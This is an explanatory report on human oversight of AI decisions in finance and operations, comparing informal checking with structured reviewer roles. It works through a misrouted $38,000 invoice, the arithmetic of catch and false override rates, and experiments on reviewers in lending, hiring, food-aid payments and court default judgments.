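# Human Oversight of AI Decisions in Finance and Operations: Informal Checking and Structured Roles

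## What it means for a person to check an AI decision

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. In finance and operations, this usually means that an employee looks at the software's output, such as a loan score, a proposed payment or a forecast of next week's demand, before the firm acts on it, or sometimes afterwards. When customers, auditors or regulators ask what happens if the software makes a mistake, the firm answers that an employee checks its output. How many mistakes the employee catches depends a good deal on what the firm means by checking.

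*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgment, a set standard or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign people to it and train them. It is effective when it makes harm rarer or less severe, which a person's presence alone does not guarantee.

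### The decisions and the systems

The decisions are mostly routine. Lenders decide whom to lend to and at what rate. Finance departments decide which payments to release and which account a cost belongs in. Investigators work through alerts about possible fraud. Retailers and manufacturers set prices, forecast demand, order stock and direct work in warehouses. Some mistakes take much longer to discover than others. A bad forecast is usually clear within weeks, while a bad loan may not be apparent for years, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

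Much of what firms call AI in these settings is simple. Accounts departments have long used the three-way match, which compares the supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received (Averkamp, *What is the three-way match?*). Accounting software can do this with fixed rules. The program described in Microsoft's *Three-way matching* tests whether price differences fall within a set tolerance and whether quantities agree. Scoring models such as logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about an applicant and turns the total into a probability, are slightly more complex. These models are so established that the European Central Bank has proposed that their use in credit scoring should generally not count as high-risk AI, according to the consultancy iason.

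More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI, according to a February 2026 ECB speech. None of the 13 banks in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reported using generative AI, which produces text, for credit scoring or fraud detection. They used older machine learning, which learns patterns from past cases. Financial firms are adopting newer tools for other work. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms. Among the traditional institutions, 75% used generative AI and 45% used agentic AI, which carries out several steps on its own. Firms volunteered for the survey and reported their own AI use, so these figures are probably too high.

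The reviewer's task depends on the type of system. Anyone with access to a fixed rule can read it and see where it will fail. A score comes with little explanation. A language model can misread a document and still produce a fluent, plausible summary of it.

### One invoice, checked two ways

Suppose a manufacturer receives a $38,000 invoice from a consultancy for moving its sales data to a new system. An AI system extracts the supplier, date, tax and total from the PDF, assigns the cost to "IT services" in the ledger and drafts the bookkeeping entry. It then finds a purchase order for the same amount and proposes payment on Friday. Existing software covers each step. The accounting assistant in *AccountAgent* (2026) extracts amounts and suppliers and drafts the entries, and the agents listed in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) propose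 and execute payments.

The AI's proposal is wrong because the procurement department has not yet approved the purchase. Since last autumn the firm has required procurement to approve any invoice above $25,000, but nobody updated the AI's instructions, which still give the old limit of $50,000. The purchase order is marked "pending" in a field that the instructions never mention. The error is taken from a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), where an AI agent passes a $45,000 invoice because the amounts match, although the order shows procurement approval as pending and the supplier's record is flagged for procurement review.

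Suppose first that the proposal goes to whichever accounts clerk is free, and that the clerk has a queue to clear before Friday. The screen shows the invoice beside the extracted data, with no warnings. The clerk compares the supplier and the total and finds both correct, so the clerk approves the proposal and the firm pays.

This clerk is using the system much as its designers intended. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a working invoice system that sends a document to a person when an automatic check fails or when the software's confidence falls below a threshold, typically 80–90%. Reviewers spend about 45 seconds on each flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand. For documents that aren't flagged, the screen offers "rapid confirmation without granular inspection". The automatic checks concern the document itself: whether subtotal and tax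 add up to the total, whether the invoice date precedes the due date, and whether the tax rate is legal. When these checks pass, the system raises its confidence in those fields to near certainty. The manufacturer's invoice would pass them all. The confidence score measures only whether the software has read the invoice correctly, which it has, and nothing on the screen helps the clerk judge whether the firm ought to pay.

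This is *informal checking*, in which whoever handles the case reviews the AI's output with no set method, protected time, record or measure of success. The firm can truthfully tell its auditor that a person approved the payment, but it does not know how many wrong proposals its clerks stop.

Now suppose the firm has a *structured oversight role*, a named job of reviewing AI decisions with defined cases, authority, time, training, records and measured results. The accountant who holds the job reviews every AI proposal above $25,000, every change to a supplier's bank details and a random sample of the rest, with two hours set aside for this each morning. Following her checklist, she opens the procurement system before reading the AI's summary. She sees "pending", holds the payment, which she can do without anyone's permission, and records the reason. By the end of the month her log contains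 four holds with the same cause, and the team that maintains the AI corrects the outdated limit. The firm also plants known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in her queue and counts how many she finds.

She could still miss the field, but the firm would have some chance of finding out. This takes up her time and slows payments, and a job title alone would achieve very little. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer is typically a subject expert or a specialist trained to detect AI failures, and the design of the job has received too little attention. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally appointed overseers, they found a risk that it would be unclear which overseer was responsible.

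### What a review can produce

Most reviews end with a correct output left as it was. The rest end in one of four ways.

| Result | In the invoice example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Error caught | The accountant holds the payment that lacks approval | The firm avoids an unauthorised payment |
| Error accepted | The clerk approves it | The firm pays, and its records show a human approval |
| Right output spoiled | A reviewer moves the cost from "IT services", where it belongs, to "equipment" | The books contain an error that the AI had not made |
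| Doubtful case escalated | A reviewer cannot tell which approval limit applies and asks the head of procurement | The payment waits, and a senior person spends time on it |

An *override* is a human decision that departs from what the AI recommended. The first and third rows of the table both involve overrides, so the number of overrides alone is a poor measure of review quality. We can separate the two cases by measuring the *catch rate*, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the *false override rate*, the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Whether review lowers the total number of errors depends on both rates and on how often the AI is wrong. Catching an error requires correcting it as well as noticing it. A reviewer who spots a wrong account code and replaces it with another wrong code has overridden the AI without correcting the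 error.

*Escalation* means passing an undecided case to someone with more authority or expertise because the system or the first reviewer is unsure. If that person, such as the head of procurement, just trusts that the first reviewer has checked the case, escalation delays the decision without adding scrutiny.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

The clerk's approval is a case of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both of its forms: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. The clerk did both. The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. For example, a stock planner might rewrite every forecast after one week of poor forecasts.

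Researchers have distinguished between relying on automation too much and relying on it too little for decades. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called the two errors "misuse" and "disuse", and traces the name "algorithm aversion" to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Newer work often uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. In the terms of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a firm wants a reviewer who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

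A person checking AI advice can err by following wrong advice or by failing to follow right advice, and over many decisions one error can become less common without the other becoming more common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young adults from nine countries who had done the same task earlier. In the easier trials with AI advice, the comparison group followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and failed to follow right advice 45.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% and 44.4% for the cadets. Military training or something else made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, but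 it did not make them more likely to follow right advice.

The second pair of figures is weaker because Kahn and colleagues counted any failure to switch to the right answer as aversion. They acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answer. Aircraft identification is also very different from accounts payable. An invoice system is right far more often than the advice in this experiment was. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias where the automation was consistently accurate.

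Operations research has also found both failures. According to the literature review in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, some people put too much weight on algorithms and others abandon them after minor mistakes. Both can occur in the same firm. Clerks may approve invoices without reading them while planners resist the forecasting tool. A single employee may approve routine cases unread and distrust the system on unusual ones, where it might be more accurate than the employee. A campaign to make staff more sceptical could then lead them to spoil more good outputs, while invoices still go unread.

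### Three levels of involvement

So far the person has been looking at individual cases, but people can also oversee a system without reviewing each case. The usual vocabulary for these kinds of oversight has three terms, which *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) credits to EU guidelines from 2019.

- **Review of each case**, or "human in the loop": a person confirms or corrects the system's outputs as part of the decision.
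- **Supervision of a running system**, or "human on the loop": the system acts by itself while a person watches its performance and intervenes when something looks wrong.
- **Authority over use**, or "human in command": people decide whether the system runs at all, and for which purposes.

At the manufacturer, the accountant works at the first level. A payments manager who tracks how many proposals she holds each week works at the second. The finance director, who can forbid AI proposals for new suppliers, works at the third.

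According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), case review is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Supervision depends on vigilance, which fades. Review of overall performance figures from the top works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with case review kept for decisions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people. People cannot approve every action of a system that works through a long series of steps, so supervisors need a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

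The legal scholar Johann Laux and the philosopher Kevin Baum draw a sharper distinction, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts. They treat a person whose approval the process requires as part of that process, while an overseer stands outside it and can stop or correct what it produces. By this definition, routine compulsory approval is not oversight. The definition is stricter than ordinary usage, and a compulsory approver who investigates can still stop a bad payment. But it explains why the clerk's click is weak evidence that anyone checked the payment, since the payment needed the click to go out whether or not anyone had looked.

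The banks in the ECB workshops interpreted "human in the loop" in different ways. For some, it meant only that an employee could explain a credit decision to a customer who asked. People also don't review every AI decision. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), as reported by The Stack, found that 55% of AI uses in 2024 involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those could make a range of decisions alone and involved people only in critical or ambiguous ones. These figures are getting old, and firms could respond to a new survey until the end of July 2026, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026).

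### The four-eyes check

Long before AI, financial firms used *four-eyes checks*, in which a second person must approve a decision or payment before it takes effect. According to *Four eyes*, in the Association of Corporate Treasurers' ACT Wiki, the aim is that no employee should be able to both commit and conceal fraud or error in the ordinary course of work. In a company treasury, for example, the front office agrees a deal and the back office sends the money. Banks apply the same idea to loan approvals, payments and the custody of assets. The Basel Core Principles, the international standards for bank supervision published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), list double signatures and cross-checking as forms of four-eyes check. They also call for different people to make commitments on the bank's behalf, pay out its funds and keep its accounts.

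Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* requires the second person to be independent and competent. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Before the manufacturer bought its system, a clerk entered each invoice and a supervisor approved it, so two people had read the document. Now the AI enters the invoice and the clerk approves it, so only one person has read it, perhaps briefly. The firm may still call this a four-eyes check, counting the software as the first pair of eyes. Requiring the supervisor's signature again would bring back a second person, but if the clerk and supervisor both work from the same AI summary, neither will see the word "pending".

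## When review lowers the number of errors

Adding a reviewer can leave a firm with more errors than it had before, because reviewers sometimes introduce more mistakes than they correct.

### The condition for review to pay

Six quantities decide whether review is worth its cost.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | The AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong |
| h | The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects |
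| f | The false override rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes |
| L | The loss the firm avoids each time the reviewer corrects an error |
| K | The loss the firm suffers each time the reviewer spoils a right decision |
| c | The cost of reviewing one case, mostly the reviewer's time |

Review pays when

h·e·L − f·(1 − e)·K > c

The first term is the average saving per case. A share e of the cases are wrong, the reviewer corrects a share h of those, and each correction saves L. The second term is the average damage per case. A share 1 − e of the cases are right, the reviewer wrongly changes a share f of those, and each wrong change costs K. Review is worthwhile only if the difference between the two terms exceeds the cost of reviewing a case.

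*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a closely related rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review has a lower expected cost than immediate acceptance when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the software has read a field correctly and r is the probability that the field is still wrong after review. Splitting r into errors the reviewer missed and errors the reviewer introduced turns this rule into the condition above, provided that both kinds of error cost the same. Under Lonkar's rule, no single confidence threshold suits every field. A wrong payment amount costs more than a wrong description, so the amount is worth checking even when the software's confidence is fairly high. The rule also implies that a poor or expensive reviewer may not be worth using at any level of confidence.

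### A worked example

Suppose the manufacturer's AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 400 wrong, so e is 4%. The accounts clerk reviews every decision, catches 30% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones. These rates are only illustrative. The clerk corrects 120 errors (30% of 400) but spoils 192 right decisions (2% of 9,600), so the number of errors rises from 400 to 472. A false override rate of only 2% adds more errors than the clerk corrects because there are 24 right decisions for every wrong one.

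Now suppose the software flags the 1,000 decisions it is least sure of, which contain 200 of the errors, and the accountant reviews only those. She catches 70% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones. She therefore corrects 140 errors and introduces 40, and the total number of errors falls to 300. Most of the remaining errors are among the 9,000 decisions she didn't review.

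The accountant's skill alone does not explain the improvement. If she had reviewed all 10,000 decisions at the same rates, she would have corrected 280 errors but changed 480 correct decisions to wrong ones, a worse result than the clerk's.

| Errors left, from 400 | Reviews all 10,000 decisions | Reviews the 1,000 flagged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk (h = 30%, f = 2%) | 472 | 356 |
| Accountant (h = 70%, f = 5%) | 600 | 300 |

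Flagging helps both reviewers because 20% of the flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 4% of all outputs. Review lowers the number of errors only if h divided by f is greater than the number of right outputs per wrong one, which is 24 for all outputs and 4 for the flagged ones. The clerk's ratio is 15 and the accountant's is 14, so either of them would add more errors than they remove if they reviewed every output, but would reduce errors if they reviewed only the flagged ones.

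Review can save money even when it adds errors, if the errors it corrects cost more than the ones it introduces. Suppose an uncorrected error costs the firm $500, a spoiled decision costs $100, and each review costs $2 (three minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour). The clerk's corrections then save $60,000, the spoiled decisions cost $19,200, and the reviews cost $20,000. The firm is $20,800 better off, even though it has 72 more errors. If a spoiled decision also costs $500, the firm loses $56,000.

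The firm could also spend the money on a better system. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, compared AI-reviewed drafts by Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, with unreviewed drafts by the larger Sonnet. Neither approach left errors in the final drafts, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The test covered only 20 sets of documents, too few to reveal rare errors.

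### Ability and readiness to object

The accountant catches more errors than the clerk but also wrongly changes more correct outputs. She might be better at spotting errors, or she might simply object more often. *Signal detection theory*, a psychological theory of how people tell signals from noise, separates these two explanations. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence a person needs before objecting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

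The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes −0.52 and 70% becomes 0.52. A reviewer who objects to right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero. The clerk's d′ is −0.52 − (−2.05), or about 1.5, and the accountant's is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. The accountant is therefore both better at telling right from wrong and more willing to object. The calculation assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs, and it counts every justified objection as a correction.

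Telling the clerk to be more sceptical would change the clerk's criterion but leave d′ at 1.5. To catch 70% of the errors, the clerk would also have to change about 16% of the right outputs, and the total would rise from 400 errors to about 1,630. If the clerk objected only to the outputs that seemed most clearly wrong, catching 9% of errors and wrongly changing 0.2% of right outputs, the total would fall to about 380. No other criterion would do noticeably better. To get much below 380 errors while reviewing every decision, the firm has to make it easier for the clerk to tell which outputs are wrong.

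Gaube and colleagues list obstacles such as badly designed screens, too little time to look, and lapses in attention, motivation or training. The clerk's screen did not show that the $38,000 invoice lacked approval, so a more sceptical clerk would have held more invoices but had no reason to single out that one.

AI advice can also change a person's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before saying yes, without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants saw recommendations from GPT-4, now an old model, that were right 70% of the time. They needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people who worked without AI, but neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. Participants with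 more relevant knowledge had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on the criterion. The task was very different from reviewing accounts payable, but the result suggests that a firm tracking only its reviewers' accuracy could miss a change in the kinds of mistakes they make.

### Rare errors and heavy workloads

The catch rate also depends on how common errors are. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of the effect from laboratories, simulated baggage screening by trained airport staff, and real breast cancer screening.

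*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of them, although they knew the percentage in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose, which is what we would expect if the students became readier to flag cells as cancerous. In many invoice systems, errors are much rarer than 10%.

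Some of this reluctance is reasonable. When 24 outputs are right for every wrong one, mild suspicions are usually mistaken, and a reviewer who acted on all of them would spoil a lot of good work. The reluctance becomes harmful when a missed error does far more damage than an unnecessary objection, as when a large payment goes to a fraudster.

Reviewers may also stop checking because the effort no longer seems worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts against company accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A full check counted as 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to the break-even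 rate. An employee who reasoned the same way would stop checking once the AI became accurate enough, and the catch rate would fall to almost zero.

Some evidence points to errors on common cases rather than rare ones. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies that a model had passed to humans. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy did worse on that type than people who saw a balanced mix. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even split and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. Whichever effect is stronger in a finance department, h and f are likely to change with the mix of cases a reviewer sees. The accountant's 70% on flagged cases might be much lower on the full 10,000, so the 600 errors in the table above could be too low or too high.

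Workload also matters because reviewers have limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review needs cannot exceed the reviewers' available time. The accountant has two hours each morning, or about 42 hours a month. If 1,000 flagged cases arrive each month and each needs five minutes, she needs 83 hours. She can leave about half the cases unread or give each one about half the time it needs. The paper cites research finding that when patent examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

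A long queue also raises c. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), time spent checking one draft delays all the work waiting behind it. When the office is busier, a draft has to look riskier before checking it is worth the delay. The firm learns only of the errors that someone finds, so it may not notice the consequences, and the AI will seem to have improved if tired reviewers catch fewer errors.

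### What a second checker adds

The usual argument for a four-eyes check assumes that the two checkers are independent. If each catches 60% of the errors they review, the first misses 40% and the second reduces that to 16%. But if the second checker catches only 20% of the errors the first missed, the second review reduces the share of missed errors only from 40% to 32%.

Testing each checker separately would not reveal the problem. Working alone, the second checker could still catch 60% of all errors by finding 87% of those the first catches and 20% of those the first misses. Their catches can overlap this much because some errors are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard, particularly when both people read the same AI summary. The second checker may also look less carefully because a colleague has already approved the payment.

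Adding people to a majority vote can increase errors. If three people independently judge a case, each with probability p of being correct, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p when p is below one half. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern in the blood cell experiment. When only 10% of cells were cancerous, the average student missed more than half of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. The students shared a reluctance to call a cell cancerous, so their mistakes did not cancel out.

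A four-eyes check doesn't use such a vote, because one objection is enough to stop a payment. Adding a second checker therefore can't reduce the number of errors caught, provided the first works as carefully as before. But it can increase the number of false objections. If two independent checkers each wrongly stop 2% of correct payments, together they stop almost 4%, or about 380 of the 9,600 correct decisions in the worked example.

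### Sending the right cases to review

The accountant's result depended on software that put half the errors into a tenth of the cases. AI systems differ in how well they can do this, even when they are equally accurate. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated how confident it was in its answer. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and treated the rest as sent to a human reviewer. The overall share of correct results is then

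(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. The researchers chose a review threshold for each system using half the cases. On the other half, they tested whether they could be 95% confident that at least 76% of final results would be right. Both systems passed, but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. The difference came from their stated confidence. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

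No human reviewed any of these answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, so reviewing every case could not have raised the total above 90%. They also calculated that, to pass the test, reviewers had to get at least 80.5% of their cases right with GPT-5.4 and at least 67.7% with Sonnet 5. A firm could measure whether its own reviewers reach these minimums.

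The share of cases needing review also depends on the chosen target. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the closest workable threshold for Qwen sent far more cases to review than the target required. The ten-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is therefore one example of how much review better flagging can save, and it could be quite different for another target or for invoices.

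### A simulation of food-aid payments

Chohlas-Wood (2026) examined what happens when the reviewer's success varies in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. SNAP is the US food-aid programme for low-income households. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate is the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. Staff can reduce it by rechecking cases before payment, but they don't have time to recheck every case.

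The simulation used real errors from government audits to compare three ways of directing staff. With *risk scores*, a statistical model picks the cases most likely to contain an error, and staff search chosen parts of each case, such as earned income. Searching a part takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. With *AI flags*, a language model points to a specific discrepancy. Checking it takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. With the *combined* method, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

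Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% limit, 25 fell below it with risk scores, 19 with AI flags and 26 with the combined method. Where both risk scores and the combined method succeeded, risk scores typically took about seven times as much staff time. The results changed when Chohlas-Wood varied how often reviewers corrected real errors that the AI had flagged.

| Flagged errors corrected by reviewers | Jurisdictions below 6%, AI flags only | Jurisdictions below 6%, combined |
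|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% (main assumption) | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

A weak reviewer worsened the combined method's results slightly more than a weak AI did. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, instead of 80%, the method still succeeded in 25 of the 27 jurisdictions. Staff might find an unflagged error later in an ordinary search, but they never returned to a case after checking its flags, so any error they missed there remained. Better ordinary searches reduced the AI's advantage. When their success rate rose from 50% to 80%, risk scores alone succeeded in all 27 jurisdictions, and their cost fell from seven times that of the combined method to 2.8 times.

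The AI in this simulation is hypothetical. Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would flag 80% of detectable errors, that 80% of its flags would be real, and that each check was independent of the others. The simulated reviewers never spoil a correct payment, so the false override rate, f, is zero. This assumption matters little for flagged cases, because reviewers would correct 64 real errors out of 100 flags, and even a false override rate of 5% would spoil only one of the 20 cases flagged by mistake. Ordinary searches cover many more correct entries, so the assumption probably makes those searches look better than they are.

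### Finding the real values

The food-aid simulation and *READY or Not* both assume how often the reviewer succeeds. They can show how much the results depend on that assumption, but finding out whether a real reviewer catches 30% or 70% of errors requires measurement. A firm can't get this figure from its ordinary records, because a missed error looks the same in them as a correct output. Lonkar proposes testing reviewers on samples of known machine errors and of correct outputs, which would give h and f separately.

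Even the AI's own error rate is hard to establish when it is low. Lonkar calculates that a firm would need to check about 2,995 independent fields and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, so the software may misread all of them in the same way. Because such errors aren't independent, the firm would have to check more fields.

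## Controlled experiments on reviewers

In a controlled experiment, researchers know the right answer to each case or can work it out afterwards, which a firm usually can't. They can also give AI advice to some people and not to others, and compare the results. Recent experiments have covered lending, hiring, court files and budget documents.

### Choosing borrowers and job applicants

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. The experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recruited 705 banking and 706 human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

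The applicants were 528 members of the public from the same countries. For the hiring task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, they received a loan of 100 points, which a pretend project turned into 300, and decided how much, if any, of the 300 to repay. They repaid 108 points on average.

The researchers used these results to train models that predict how well an applicant will do. The fair version used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory version also used gender and nationality. Each professional worked with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or no AI, and picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The screen listed the applicants' characteristics and, in the AI conditions, the AI's grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and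 warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. A lender received whatever that applicant repaid. An employer received four points for each sum the applicant had solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, and lenders earned €4.40 on average and employers €6.00.

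The AI's grades had little effect. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, the widest gap in the experiment, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time.

| Average performance of applicants | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by those the participants picked | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by those the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
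| Hiring: correct sums by those the participants picked | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by those the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, with or without AI, although following the AI's advice every time would have earned them more. The table may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test their models.

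The AI did affect who benefited. Without it, participants tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the discriminatory AI, which graded men and Germans higher, they favoured men and Germans. The evidence is weaker for gender than for nationality, because the grade for gender had only a marginal influence when the researchers separated it from the other grades.

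### Reading the 55% figure

The conference paper on this experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The Commission's own news article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), can give the opposite impression. It accurately reports that overseers were "just as likely to follow advice from AI systems" whether or not the systems were fair, but without the 55% figure this sounds as if people accepted whatever the AI recommended.

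The participants did not blindly accept the AI's advice. If they had, they would have picked the better-graded applicant every time, but their rate was much closer to the 50% expected from chance. Algorithm aversion fits better, since they lost money by ignoring good advice. But they may not have had anything against the AI, because people who were mostly guessing would have produced similar figures. The participants also chose no better than at random without AI advice, and afterwards they rated both AIs as fairly accurate.

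Participants ignored most of the advice, but it still had some influence on their decisions, even after the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics. Worryingly for oversight, the discriminatory AI had as much influence as the fair one, despite the warning, so some of its discrimination passed into those decisions.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair AI could help a biased person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would score 7 and a man 6, and an employer prefers men unless the woman is at least two points better. If a fair AI predicts both scores perfectly, the employer sees a one-point gap and picks the man. Without AI, the employer has to guess, and might estimate 8 and 5 and pick the woman. But in the experiment, participants' stated preferences for one gender or nationality influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

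### Explanations that people avoid

The Commission's experiment showed participants the AI's reasons whether they wanted to see them or not. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) made this a choice. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they decided between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as low risk and the other as high risk. They could look at the AI's prediction, and many could also ask for an explanation.

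When the explanation revealed that the AI had marked down borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. The recommendation was the profitable one, so a lender interested only in repayment would count the override as a mistake, while a lender that wanted to avoid discrimination would count it as a corrected error. A firm has to decide which standard to apply before it can measure a catch rate or a false override rate for loans.

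About 80% of participants looked at the prediction, but only about 45% of those offered an explanation chose to see it. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others received $1.00 if the borrower repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation. In a version that drew attention to checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those with the fixed bonus. The gap nearly vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. This suggests that participants avoided explanations because evidence of discrimination would make the profitable choice uncomfortable, not simply because they disliked extra reading.

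In a second experiment, which removed the conflict between profit and fairness, people still undervalued explanations. Participants saw a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. They were then told, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they now knew that a label based on the gap was probably wrong. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researcher led them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

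The certificate is *soft information*, knowledge about a case that is hard to put in a data field. Loan officers often justify overrides by citing what they know about a borrower. To use that knowledge well, they need to know whether the AI's prediction already accounts for it or is wrong because it was missing. Chan's participants mostly didn't see this connection on their own.

### Checking debt cases against the file

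AI helped more when reviewers could check its advice against documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt collection cases in Los Angeles. A court grants a default judgment to the party that sued when the other party never responds. Court staff are supposed to check that the debt collector's papers meet a list of legal requirements, but they have about four minutes per case. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

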